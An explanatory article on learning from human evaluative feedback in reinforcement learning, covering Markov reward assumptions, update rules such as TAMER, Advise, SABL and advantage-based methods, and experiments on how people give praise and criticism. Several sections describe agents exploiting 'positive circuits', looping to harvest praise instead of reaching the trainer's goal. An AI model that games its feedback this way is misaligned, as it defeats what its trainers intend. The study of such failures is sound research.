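# Human Evaluative Feedback and Markov Reward: How the Learning Update Differs and Why It Matters for Alignment

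## What a Markov reward function assumes and what human feedback is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase their long-run total. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the rewards, such as the score of a game or a point for each can that a cleaning robot picks up. For many tasks nobody knows how to write such a rule, though people can often tell good behaviour from bad when they see it. Researchers have therefore let people supply the rewards, either by watching robots and game-playing agents as they learn or by judging the answers of language models.

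A person who gives an agent +1 as praise may well mean something different from what a programmed reward of +1 means. The learning algorithm treats the two numbers identically, so replacing programmed reward with human feedback may break an assumption the algorithm relies on.

### The decision process and its quantities

The usual model of the problem is the Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the present state holds everything about the past that matters for what happens next. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π, where π(a|s) is the probability of choosing a in s. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards from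 now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent is myopic, meaning that only the immediate reward counts. A reward of +1 on every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 when γ is 0.9, and 100 when γ is 0.99. How far ahead in time the agent looks also depends on how long each step lasts. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, mention a project that used a γ of 0.99 with steps of 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was discounted to about 13% of its value.

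Three more quantities measure a policy's expected performance. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better or worse that action is than the policy's average from the same state.

A robot has to reach its charging dock from a room with two exits. It docks in one step through the door and in two through the corridor. Docking earns 10, everything else earns 0, and γ is 0.9, so the door has an action value of 10 and the corridor 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. These values don't depend on the robot's policy, because it has nothing left to decide after the first move. The advantages do. If the robot picks each exit half the time, V is 9.5, and the advantages are +0.5 for the door and −0.5 for the corridor.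 If it always uses the door, V is 10 and the corridor's advantage drops to −1. If the room also has a third exit, a three-step detour with an action value of 8.1, then the corridor has an advantage of +0.9 for a robot that always takes the detour. The corridor's advantage therefore falls from +0.9 to −1 as the robot improves, even though the rewards stay the same. Much of the argument about human feedback is over whether praise behaves like the action value, which stays at 9, or like the advantage, which changes with the policy.

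### Two ways to learn from a reward

One family of algorithms learns values. After each step the agent compares what it expected with what it got plus what it now expects, and the gap is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

It then moves its estimate part of the way toward closing the gap, V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, where α is the step size. For example, the robot might currently estimate 4 for the room and 6 for the corridor, both too low. It walks into the corridor and receives 0. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4, so with α = 0.5 the estimate for the room rises from 4 to 4.7. One step later it docks and receives 10. The error is 10 + 0 − 6 = 4, so the estimate for the corridor rises from 6 to 8. On the next trip, the robot will use this better estimate to update the one for the room, so the reward at the end spreads back to the moves that led there.

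The other family changes the policy directly. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, and a policy-gradient step shifts them after each action:

θ ← θ + α · A(s, a) · ∇ ln π(a|s)

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. For example, the robot with two exits could keep one number for each exit and choose each with probability proportional to e raised to its number. Both numbers start at 0, so it picks each exit half the time. If it takes the door, the gradient is +0.5 for the door's number and −0.5 for the corridor's. With an advantage of +0.5 and α = 1, the numbers become +0.25 and −0.25, and the chance of choosing the door rises from 50% to 62%.

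The formula also works with Q in place of A, but subtracting V from Q to get A removes noise without changing the average direction of the update. With A, the first trial raises the door's number by 0.25 whichever exit the robot takes. With Q, the number rises by 5 if the robot takes the door and falls by 4.5 if it takes the corridor, which averages out to the same 0.25.

Actor–critic methods combine the two families. The critic learns V, and the method updates the actor, which is the policy, using the critic's temporal-difference error in place of the advantage. This is valid because the error equals the advantage on average when V is accurate. In the example, walking into the corridor gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9.5 = −0.5, which is the corridor's advantage. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) builds a method on this fact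 by replacing the critic's error with the trainer's feedback.

### Four assumptions inside the reward

All of this assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action, stays fixed, belongs to the step at which it arrives, and is one term in a sum. These assumptions are so natural for a rule written by a programmer that they are easy to miss.

Without the first two assumptions, the goal becomes unclear. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) explains that each policy has a definite expected return because the reward function is stationary, so "the best policy" has a clear meaning. A stationary reward function can still give different rewards at different moments, since only a change in its rule breaks the assumption. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma,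 2026) distinguishes a signal that varies because the state varies from one whose rule has changed.

The timing assumption is only that the r in the temporal-difference error is the reward for going from s to s′. Rewards can still come long after the moves that earned them, as a win in chess does, because the algorithm passes value back to earlier states. But a number that arrives during one step and was given for a different step corrupts the update.

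A reward is supposed to specify what the agent should achieve and leave the method to the algorithm. A chess program gets +1 for winning and nothing for capturing pieces, because a program rewarded for captures might collect them and lose the game. Each reward covers only its own step, and the agent accounts for later steps by maximizing the return, which is the sum of the rewards.

### The forms that human feedback takes

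Zhang and colleagues describe evaluative feedback as a scalar signal that a person gives while watching an agent attempt a task, to communicate how desirable its behaviour is. The signal usually comes from button presses. Knox and Stone gave their trainers two keys, worth +1 and −1, and told them that pressing faster meant stronger feedback, but did not tell them these values. MacGlashan and colleagues had people train a virtual dog with a slider that ran from −50 to 50. Its labels ranged from praise and treats down to scolding and a mild electric shock, with "Do Nothing" at zero. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) contrasts TAMER, an early method by Knox and Stone that uses the values −1, 0 and 1, with the more recent GUIDE, which uses a continuous scale from −1 to 1. Other researchers have tried to infer feedback from gestures, facial expressions, brain waves and a trainer's silence.

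Ratings and comparisons are the other common forms. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a rating as a mapping from a piece of behaviour to a number, which may be −1 or 1 (in effect a thumbs down or up) or a whole number from 1 to 10. A comparison records that one segment of behaviour is better than another, worse, or equal, without assigning a number. The choice of scale matters because even the worst rating on a scale from 1 to 10 is positive, so an agent that adds up ratings increases its total with its worst moves too.

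Comparisons are the main form of human feedback used to train language models. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that people often use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean only learning from preferences. Such methods treat feedback as evidence about a true reward function that the agent cannot observe. The paper adds that this function may not exist where judgements are subjective and perhaps inconsistent, as in matters of taste.

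### Where feedback departs from the assumptions

People's standards change over time, so the reward they give for the same behaviour can change too. Ji and Chen give the example of an agent searching for an object. An evaluator may reward it for exploring at first but mark it down for exploring later, when it should be heading for the target.

Feedback can also depend on the agent's policy. MacGlashan and colleagues found that trainers approved or disapproved of the same step depending on how the agent had behaved before, so state and action alone do not determine the feedback. In a review, Bahrpeyma treats this as established and says that such feedback is mathematically distinct from the reward in a Markov decision process and better represented as an advantage. The review cites MacGlashan and colleagues for this point, so it shows that others accept the view but adds no new evidence for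 it.

The standard fix, in theory, is to add the missing causes to the state, since any signal becomes Markov if the state includes enough. In the formal model that Metz and colleagues propose, each piece of feedback depends on a "feedback state" that covers the person's knowledge and tiredness, the interface, and the condition of the agent's own model. The state would have to include all of these. But the agent cannot see how tired its trainer is, and because its own model changes with every update, it would hardly ever meet the same state twice.

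People take time to react, so their feedback arrives at a later step than the one it evaluates. MacGlashan and colleagues put this delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so feedback on one decision would arrive 6 to 24 decisions later.

A bias towards praise mainly harms an agent that adds up scores over time, because each extra step raises its total, even if the step makes no progress. The bias has little effect on an agent that only compares the currently available actions, because the better action still scores higher when every score is slightly too high.

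Long-term judgement also breaks the summing assumption, even when the trainer is perfect, because each mark already includes future reward and summing the marks counts that reward again. Suppose the trainer of the docking robot knows the building and marks every move with its true action value. The door gets 10. The corridor gets 9 for the first move and 10 for the second. The detour gets 8.1, then 9, then 10. A myopic robot picks the highest mark and correctly goes through the door. A robot that treats the marks as rewards and sums them with γ = 0.9 gets 10 for the door, 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 for the corridor, and 8.1 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.81 × 10 = 24.3 for the detour, so it takes the longest route.

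Feedback can still be used as reward. MacGlashan and colleagues accept that standard algorithms apply if the feedback is stationary and the trainer intends the agent to maximise it. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that used the trainer's feedback, +0.5 or −0.5, directly as the reward. It learned useful policies while the feedback was consistent and did worse as the feedback became less consistent.

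### The trainer's goal and the agent's objective

Knox and Stone distinguish the task objective from the learning objective. The task objective is what the trainer wants, which the agent does not know. The learning objective is what the designer tells the agent to maximise, such as the discounted sum of future feedback. They call a policy "MDP optimal" if it maximises the return and "task optimal" if it maximises the task objective. A policy can be MDP optimal but far from task optimal.

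In Knox and Stone's example, a trainer wants a robot to come to her, so she rewards every action that fits this goal and no others. Suppose the robot starts two steps away, each step towards her earns +1, each step back earns 0, and reaching her ends the session. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to her returns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Stepping forward and back forever returns 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3, so a robot that maximises its return never reaches her. A better learning algorithm would only settle into this loop sooner, because the loop has the higher return. Knox and Stone call this kind of loop a positive circuit.

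In this example, the loop yields a higher return than reaching the trainer once γ exceeds about 0.62. At γ = 0, the robot compares +1 with 0 at each step and walks to the trainer. Myopic learning avoids the loop, but Knox and Stone point out that it loses the advantages of looking ahead. An agent that looks far ahead can work from a very simple reward, such as −1 for every step that does not reach the goal. Because this reward specifies the goal and not the path, the agent may find a better route than the trainer knows, and it can look for another if that route is blocked. A myopic agent needs feedback that specifies the right action in every situation, so the trainer has to micromanage it. Knox and Stone advise designers to choose a discount factor that suits the feedback people actually give. Trainers adapt somewhat to the algorithm they are training, but some intuitively appealing algorithms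 may not work with human feedback even after trainers have had instruction and practice.

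## Experiments on how people give praise and criticism

Most experiments on how people train agents are small. In a typical one, a few dozen people give feedback to a cartoon dog or a simulated robot that has to cross a grid of tiles. The results are still useful because several are hard to reconcile with a fixed reward function.

### One step, three dogs

The most direct evidence that feedback depends on the agent's policy comes from a single experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short tasks, to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles. An alright dog avoided them by going left and then up, which took longer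 than necessary. A good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

Participants then watched three runs and rated every step on the slider from −50 to 50. The researchers had scripted all three runs, so the dog wasn't learning. In the first two, it behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the alright route, so all participants rated the same first step and only the dog's earlier behavior differed.

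| Dog's behaviour in the first two runs | Mean rating of the step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and criticise it when it wasn't. Ratings after bad behaviour differed from those in each of the other two groups (p < 0.01 for both, corrected for multiple comparisons). A rule that depends only on the state and the action can't explain these differences, because the state and action are the same in all three rows.

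The evidence that the bad dog's step was scored above zero is weaker (p < 0.05, one-sided test). Some participants must have scored it below zero, since the median was +24 but the mean was only +9.8.

The ratings for the alright and good dogs did not differ reliably, which counts slightly against the idea that people's ratings reflect advantages. An alright dog that repeats its usual step is doing no better or worse than usual, so the step's advantage is zero, but people rated it −18.3. Perhaps they compare the dog with the ideal and rate it more leniently when they see it improve.

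The labels are another weakness. The researchers described the dog's policy to participants instead of having them work it out, so the experiment can't separate reactions to the behaviour from reactions to the description. The experiment also covers only one step in one grid, and as of late 2026 nobody seems to have published a replication.

### Reinforcement or communication

Other experiments examine what people think their feedback will do. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) distinguish reinforcement from communication. Parents who give a toddler a sticker for using the toilet may intend it as reinforcement, so that she does it again to get another sticker, or as communication, to show her that she did the right thing. For a single action, the two ideas predict the same feedback, but the predictions differ when a task has several steps and the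 learner can go back and repeat some of them.

The researchers therefore designed a task that allows backtracking. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and has to reach a house in the top right corner. The left column and the top row form a path, and the other four tiles are a garden the dog must avoid. The correct route is up, up, right, right.

Suppose a trainer gives +0.5 for each correct step, −0.5 for each wrong one and +1 for entering the house. A learner that treats the feedback as a sign of which steps are correct will learn the route. Another learner maximizes the total feedback, with a discount factor of 0.9. When it is next to the house, it can go in, which earns 1 and ends the session, or it can step down into the garden (−0.5), left onto the path (+0.5), up (+0.5) and right (+0.5), which brings it back to where it was. Repeating that loop forever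 is worth about 2.1, so this learner never goes in.

This is a positive circuit, which Ho and colleagues call a positive reward cycle. A trainer who meant the feedback as reinforcement would have to remove it by cutting the rewards along the way or punishing the detour more heavily. People who leave such circuits in place probably don't have a reward-maximising learner in mind.

People do leave positive cycles in their feedback. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs make one move each, covering every possible move on the grid, and rated each move on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The ratings around a six-step loop that goes along the path and back through the garden added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants.

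Most participants expected a dog to accept two scoldings for the sake of later praise. When asked, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, according to *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019). The researchers also calculated that a reward-maximising learner with a discount factor of 0.99 would have gone round in circles when given the feedback from 38 of the 39. These are the same participants as in the 2015 paper, so the two publications count here as one piece of evidence, not as a result and its replication.

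In one of the 2019 article's new experiments, 80 people used either a physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) or a verbal one (scolding and praise of two strengths). A biscuit is a more obvious incentive than a kind word, so the physical scale might have led people to think in terms of reinforcement. But the choice of scale made no detectable difference, as 36 of 40 people created a positive circuit with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one.

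The evidence for the communication hypothesis is less clear than the evidence against the reinforcement hypothesis. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants by their pattern of ratings, 15 fell into a group that rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even a step away from the house, which neither hypothesis predicted. Most of the 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task, so they hadn't simply misunderstood it. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first and to find the house later. Their feedback would be even worse for a reward-maximising dog, which could collect praise by pacing back and forth. In the 2015 analysis of the same data, only one of the 39 participants gave feedback suited to a reward-maximising learner.

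Ho and colleagues tested whether people would change their approach once they saw it fail. They ran three experiments with 180 people each, in which the learner actually learned from the feedback. Each participant trained either one of four reward-maximising algorithms or one of two algorithms that use the feedback to infer which policy the trainer wants. People taught all of them to stay on the path, but only the policy-inferring algorithms reliably went on to the house. Results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

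The trainers did not cut their rewards when a learner exploited them. In the first of the three experiments, they gave slightly more reward to the algorithms that could plan ahead, which are best at exploiting a circuit. Simulated trainers could teach every algorithm the task by rewarding only arrival at the house and punishing wrong moves. But the human trainers saw at most 100 steps, ten on each of ten simulated days, which may be too few for someone to realise what is going wrong and try something else.

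The instructions may also have pushed people towards communication. The researchers told participants which route the learner should take, which made every step either right or wrong. A dog owner who only wants the dog to come home, and doesn't care how, might well reward only its arrival. So the experiments support the claim that people who know the correct steps tend to give feedback on individual steps. A grid of nine tiles is too small to show whether they would do the same in a large task where they don't know the best route themselves.

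### Why people might treat feedback as a message

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) proposes that people have this habit because feedback works better on other people when it is used as a message. The paper distinguishes feedback that a learner treats as reward from feedback treated as information about value.

In one example, a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If the praise is merely a reward, she has no reason to share once he leaves the room. If she takes it as information that sharing leads to something good, she can keep sharing without him. She may also work out what the good thing is, such as a lasting friendship, and find other ways to get it. She might even come to enjoy sharing for its own sake, which would mean she has adopted her father's view of what is rewarding as well as his estimate of which actions lead to reward.

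Reinforcement is also hard work for the teacher, who has to anticipate and punish every step back that would open up a positive circuit. Larger tasks have more of these steps. A teacher who uses rewards and punishments to communicate avoids this work, but the learner then has to guess what the teacher has in mind. Ho and colleagues think this explains why humans reward and punish each other so much more than other animals do.

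This argument concerns how teaching ought to work, and its main evidence about how people do teach is the 2015 dog study. Better independent support comes from research on how people punish each other. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2020) report four experiments in *Punishment*. People expected a punishment with a clear message but no cost to the offender to work as well as one that imposed a cost, and in some situations they preferred it. They readily looked for the message in a punishment, and they expected offenders to learn more when the message was easier to understand. In the journal version, *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) conclude that people respond to punishment as a signal to interpret.

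If that is right, the size of a penalty can be a poor guide to its meaning, which is a problem for an algorithm that receives only the size. But much of this evidence concerns what people expect punishment to do, and they could be wrong.

Observers can also learn different things from the same punishment. MIT's *Learning from punishment* describes experiments in which participants read about an authority punishing someone in an imaginary society. How much the punishment changed their opinion of the authority or the act depended on their prior beliefs about both.

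### The lean towards praise

People also tend to praise more than they criticise. The best-known figures come from *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), in which 18 people trained a simulated robot to bake a cake in a game called Sophie's Kitchen. The task had about 10,000 states. Trainers could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse up or down. On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive.

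The researchers first attributed this to the robot's progress, since a robot that does more right should get more praise. But the bias was already there in the first quarter of training, before the robot behaved correctly. In that quarter, 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive rewards than negative, according to a 2008 article by Thomaz and Breazeal that Knox and Stone cite.

Knox and Stone then looked at data from two of their earlier experiments. In one, 27 people had trained an agent to play Tetris, and in the other, 19 had trained a simulated car to get up a hill by rocking back and forth. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive feedback than negative in total, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents never learned to clear even ten lines a game, but their trainers still gave more praise than criticism.

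Thomaz and colleagues suggest two explanations. Trainers may see the robot as a pupil who needs encouragement, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from praise. Or they may give up on criticism because it seems to have no effect. The robot's algorithm changes its estimates after a negative reward, but the robot doesn't visibly react, so it seems to ignore the trainer.

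The second explanation implies that the bias should depend on how the agent responds, and some evidence supports this. In a later experiment by Knox and Stone, 42 people trained agents with different discount factors to cross a grid. Two thirds of them gave mostly positive feedback, including all ten trainers of the fully myopic agent. At discount factors of 0.99 and above, however, most trainers gave mostly negative feedback. One trainer in the 0.9 group complained that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and only the punishment key worked. Agents with high discount factors also behaved worse, partly because of the praise itself, so their trainers had more to criticise.

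The bias also disappears in Ho and colleagues' experiment where people rated 24 dogs making one move each. The average rating was −0.03, which is not distinguishable from zero. These participants had to rate every possible move, good or bad, whereas the trainers in Sophie's Kitchen decided when to respond. So the bias may come more from which actions people choose to comment on than from how generously they rate a given action. None of these studies tested this directly, and the tasks differ in other ways too. If this explanation is right, an interface that asks for a rating at every step might remove much of the bias.

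Sophie's trainers also used rewards to tell the robot what to do next, a use that a Markov decision process doesn't provide for. The game let them attach a reward to an object, and the instructions clearly described rewards as feedback. Yet 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded the empty bowl or the empty baking tray while it was still on the shelf, when the robot had done nothing useful with it. Thomaz and colleagues interpreted these rewards as guidance, such as "pick this up", but the algorithm treated them as rewards for the current state. Many trainers stopped using object rewards when they saw that these had no effect, so the habit partly reflects an interface that encouraged it.

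### Why feedback tapers off

Trainers often give less feedback as training goes on, and researchers have noticed this in quite different settings. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001) put a learning program into LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, where 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments over five months. That is only about a dozen per person, and the decline there could just be people losing interest. *Learning Something from Nothing* cites another form of tapering, in which users give more neutral feedback over time, and concludes that people's teaching strategies may be non-stationary.

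MacGlashan and colleagues suggest two reasons why praise tapers off. Trainers may get tired, or their feedback may depend on the policy, so that a step that counted as progress at the start earns less praise once it is routine. They also point out that tapering can be a sensible strategy, because a trainer who gradually withdraws praise saves effort and doesn't have to announce that training is over.

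Why a reward is missing matters to an algorithm designer. If trainers are tired, a missing reward is not evidence about the agent, but if they are reacting to the policy, it means the agent is now doing what they want.

The clearest measurements come from Ho and colleagues, who had 41 people train a dog over 13 simulated days. The dog was scripted to improve for four days and then follow the correct route perfectly for seven. The reward for a correct step started at around 0.9 and fell by about 0.05 a day, but was still 0.43 on day 12. The total reward for the six-step loop the dog walked that day was no longer distinguishable from zero. In a shorter version with only two perfect days, the total was still +0.67. So people withdraw praise from a dog that has learned its task, but slowly and not completely.

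Policy dependence would produce such a decline, but so would fatigue. Participants had to rate every step, so they couldn't stop responding. However, the slider started in the middle each time, and a bored participant who moved it less would have given smaller rewards.

Other results suggest that fatigue doesn't fully explain how feedback changes during training. Thomaz and colleagues expected feedback to decline in Sophie's Kitchen, but the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training. By the third quarter, many trainers were giving nearly one reward per action or more. In interviews, trainers said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. Policy dependence doesn't obviously predict a rise either, so this result mainly shows that feedback doesn't always taper.

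Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, come closer to separating the two causes. They found that feedback can decline over time, but that trainers may give more of it again when the agent makes mistakes. Tiredness alone would not explain that increase. The experiment with the bad, alright and good dogs also helps, because all three groups rated the same number of runs, so any tiredness should have been about equal. Yet the average rating was positive in one group and negative in the other two. That experiment measured whether feedback was positive or negative, not how often people gave it, so it shows that policy dependence exists but not how much of the tapering it causes.

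A better test would be to let a well-trained agent get worse and see whether the trainer's feedback becomes stronger again. The dog in Ho and colleagues' longer experiment did relapse, on day 13, but their analysis of the rewards covers only days 2 to 12.

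## How the learning update changes with the reading of the feedback

A delivery robot reaches a junction where it can take a shortcut, a main road or a detour. It takes the detour, and its trainer presses the key worth −1. The robot's designer has to decide what that number, h, measures. It could be a reward, the long-run value of the detour, a sign that the detour was wrong, or a comparison of the detour with what the robot usually does. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that different interpretations lead to different objectives and update rules. If the designer treats h as a reward, the −1 can make the robot more likely to take the detour again.

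### Feedback as reward

A reward belongs in the temporal-difference target, together with whatever the agent expects next. Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values, uses the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[h + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose the robot's estimate for the detour is 0, its best estimate at the next junction is 3, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The target is −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, so the estimate for the detour rises from 0 to 0.85, although the trainer has just criticised it.

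This is the right response if −1 is the immediate loss from making the move, because reaching something worth 2.7 outweighs a loss of 1. If the trainer meant that the robot shouldn't have gone that way, the robot has learned the opposite. Repeating the scolding doesn't fix this, because the estimate settles at 1.7. To push it below zero, the trainer would need a punishment stronger than −2.7, a threshold that depends on estimates inside the robot that the trainer can't see.

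### Feedback as action value

Setting γ to 0 removes the future from the target and leaves

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[h − Q(s, a)]

This is ordinary regression, in which the estimate moves towards the label, so the detour's estimate drops from 0 to −0.5. Knox and Stone (2009) built TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) on this idea in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A TAMER agent keeps a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the trainer's feedback. At each step, it adjusts the model to reduce the difference between any new feedback and its prediction, then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. If there is no feedback, it skips the update, because the trainer may not be paying attention.

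The justification is that an attentive trainer can think through an action's long-term effects and judge it within moments. The algorithm then doesn't have to work out which earlier actions led to a reward at the end of a long task, which is the hardest part of reinforcement learning. In their 2021 review, Zhang and colleagues therefore equate the feedback with an action value, the return if the agent takes the action and then follows the policy the trainer has in mind. That policy stays the same while the agent learns, so the feedback labels should too.

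Knox and Stone described summing such labels over time as unnecessary computation, since the labels already define a policy. Summing can also lead to worse behavior. When the docking robot summed its trainer's marks, it counted future consequences twice and took the longest route.

The model doesn't have to predict the feedback accurately, as long as it ranks the actions in each state the way the trainer would. This helps an agent that learns from few labels in small steps, because its predictions may never reach the trainer's values. The agent usually doesn't need to experiment either, because a trainer who dislikes the current action can use feedback to lower that action's prediction until another action ranks highest. But the agent may never try a good action that the trainer doesn't know about.

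In Tetris, agents trained this way learned quickly but levelled off at a low standard of play. *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* (Knox and Stone, 2010) reports that TAMER agents cleared about 66 lines a game by their third game. Three methods that learned from programmed reward did not improve for at least their first hundred games, but eventually cleared between about 3,000 and 586,000 lines. The trainer's ability to judge play limits a TAMER agent more than the trainer's ability to play does. Zhang and colleagues mention a later version, which used a neural network, that outperformed its trainers.

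### Feedback as evidence about the right action

A trainer who says "wrong" may be judging the action rather than measuring a quantity. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) treats the label as evidence about which action is optimal and allows for mistakes. Its algorithm, Advise, has a consistency parameter, C, which is the probability that a label agrees with the optimal policy.

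Suppose an action has r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If the action is optimal, the probability of those labels is C^r × (1 − C)^w. If it isn't, the probability is (1 − C)^r × C^w. With even odds beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(a is optimal) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ), where Δ = r − w

The probability depends only on the difference between the number of "right" labels and the number of "wrong" labels. With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 80%, two give 94%, and one of each gives 50%. With C = 0.5, the labels are pure noise, so the probability stays at 50%.

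If the trainer has only one optimal action in mind, a label on one action is also evidence about the others. Advise then chooses a with a probability proportional to

C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

Each "right" label multiplies an action's odds against any other action by C/(1 − C), which is 4 when C is 0.8. If the robot at the junction has no other labels, one "wrong" label cuts the detour's probability from 33% to 11% and raises the other two actions to 44% each.

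An agent using Advise also learns a policy from programmed reward through ordinary reinforcement learning, and it multiplies that policy's probabilities by those from the feedback. For example, the robot's own experience might give the main road 60%, the shortcut 30% and the detour 10%. After one "right" label on the shortcut, the combined probabilities are 32% for the main road, 63% for the shortcut and 5% for the detour.

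With Advise, there is no need to decide how many points a "right" is worth. When Griffith and colleagues instead added the labels to the programmed reward, they tried values from 1 to 1,000, and 100 worked best in a small version of Pac-Man but 1 in a small version of Frogger. They compared the methods using a simulated teacher, on a scale where 0 means learning without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible. With a correct label on every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, against 0.54 and 0.11 for labels used as reward. When the teacher labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise was ahead in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05), but there was no clear difference in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17). Advise also had the advantage of being given the true value of C.

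In the reviews that the NeurIPS conference published with the Advise paper, one reviewer objected that counting labels in effect turns them into values. The arithmetic supports this objection, because Advise chooses exactly like an agent that scores each action by its label count and picks it with a probability proportional to e raised to a multiple of that score. Unlike a reward, however, the count stays with the action it came from and is never passed back to earlier states. Even so, Advise is hard to classify. Zhang and colleagues listed it under policy labels in 2019 and under human feedback as reward two years later.

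Advise also needs a value for C in advance. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) lists this as a limitation, along with the restriction to one trainer and the large amount of feedback required. The paper's extension estimates a separate C for each of several trainers. It alternates between inferring the right actions from the trainers' estimated reliability and re-estimating that reliability from the inferred actions. If a trainer's C falls below 0.5, the formula counts that trainer's labels in reverse.

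Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) extends the idea to trainers who often say nothing. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, assume the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ⁺ if the action seemed correct and μ⁻ if it seemed incorrect. The agent keeps a probability that each possible action is the right one. It multiplies each probability by the chance of the observed feedback if that action were right, then rescales them to add up to 1.

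Praise is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely for a correct action as for an incorrect one, whatever the values of μ. An explicit label in SABL therefore has the same weight as in Advise with C = 1 − ε. For silence, the ratio is

[(1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻] / [εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻]

With ε = 0.2, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9, the ratio is 0.35, so silence is evidence against the action. If the trainer is equally likely to stay silent whether the action is right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and silence carries no information.

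Loftin and colleagues tested SABL in an online game in which people taught a dog to run towards approaching rats. Of 126 participants, 71 finished training at least one dog. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two methods that estimated an average numerical reward for each action. Each decision was independent, so none of the methods had future feedback to sum, and the test compares treating feedback as evidence with fitting it by regression. This version of SABL assumed equal silence rates, so interpreting silence gave it no advantage. But it used only the last key press after each action, while the other methods added up all the presses. This made mistakes easier to correct in SABL and may explain part of the gap.

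Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) note in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* that trainers may also change their strategy in response to the agent. Advise and SABL both assume that labels refer to one fixed target policy, so a trainer who says "right" to the main road because it beats the detour gives misleading evidence. If the robot collects five such labels before it discovers the shortcut, it takes five "wrong" labels to cancel them.

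### Feedback as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that praise for mere improvement is useful for teaching, and that agents should be able to benefit from it. They describe three training strategies, and feedback equal to the advantage is consistent with all three. Suppose the shortcut at the junction has an action value of 10, the main road 8 and the detour 4. Assume the robot already behaves well after the junction, so these values stay fixed.

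Diminishing returns means praise for a good action fades as the agent takes that action more often. The shortcut's advantage is +6 for a robot that always takes the detour, +3 for one that splits its trips evenly between the two, and 0 for one that always takes the shortcut.

Under differential feedback, bigger improvements earn stronger praise. For example, a robot that always takes the detour gets +6 for trying the shortcut and +4 for trying the main road. The size of the label shows which decisions matter most.

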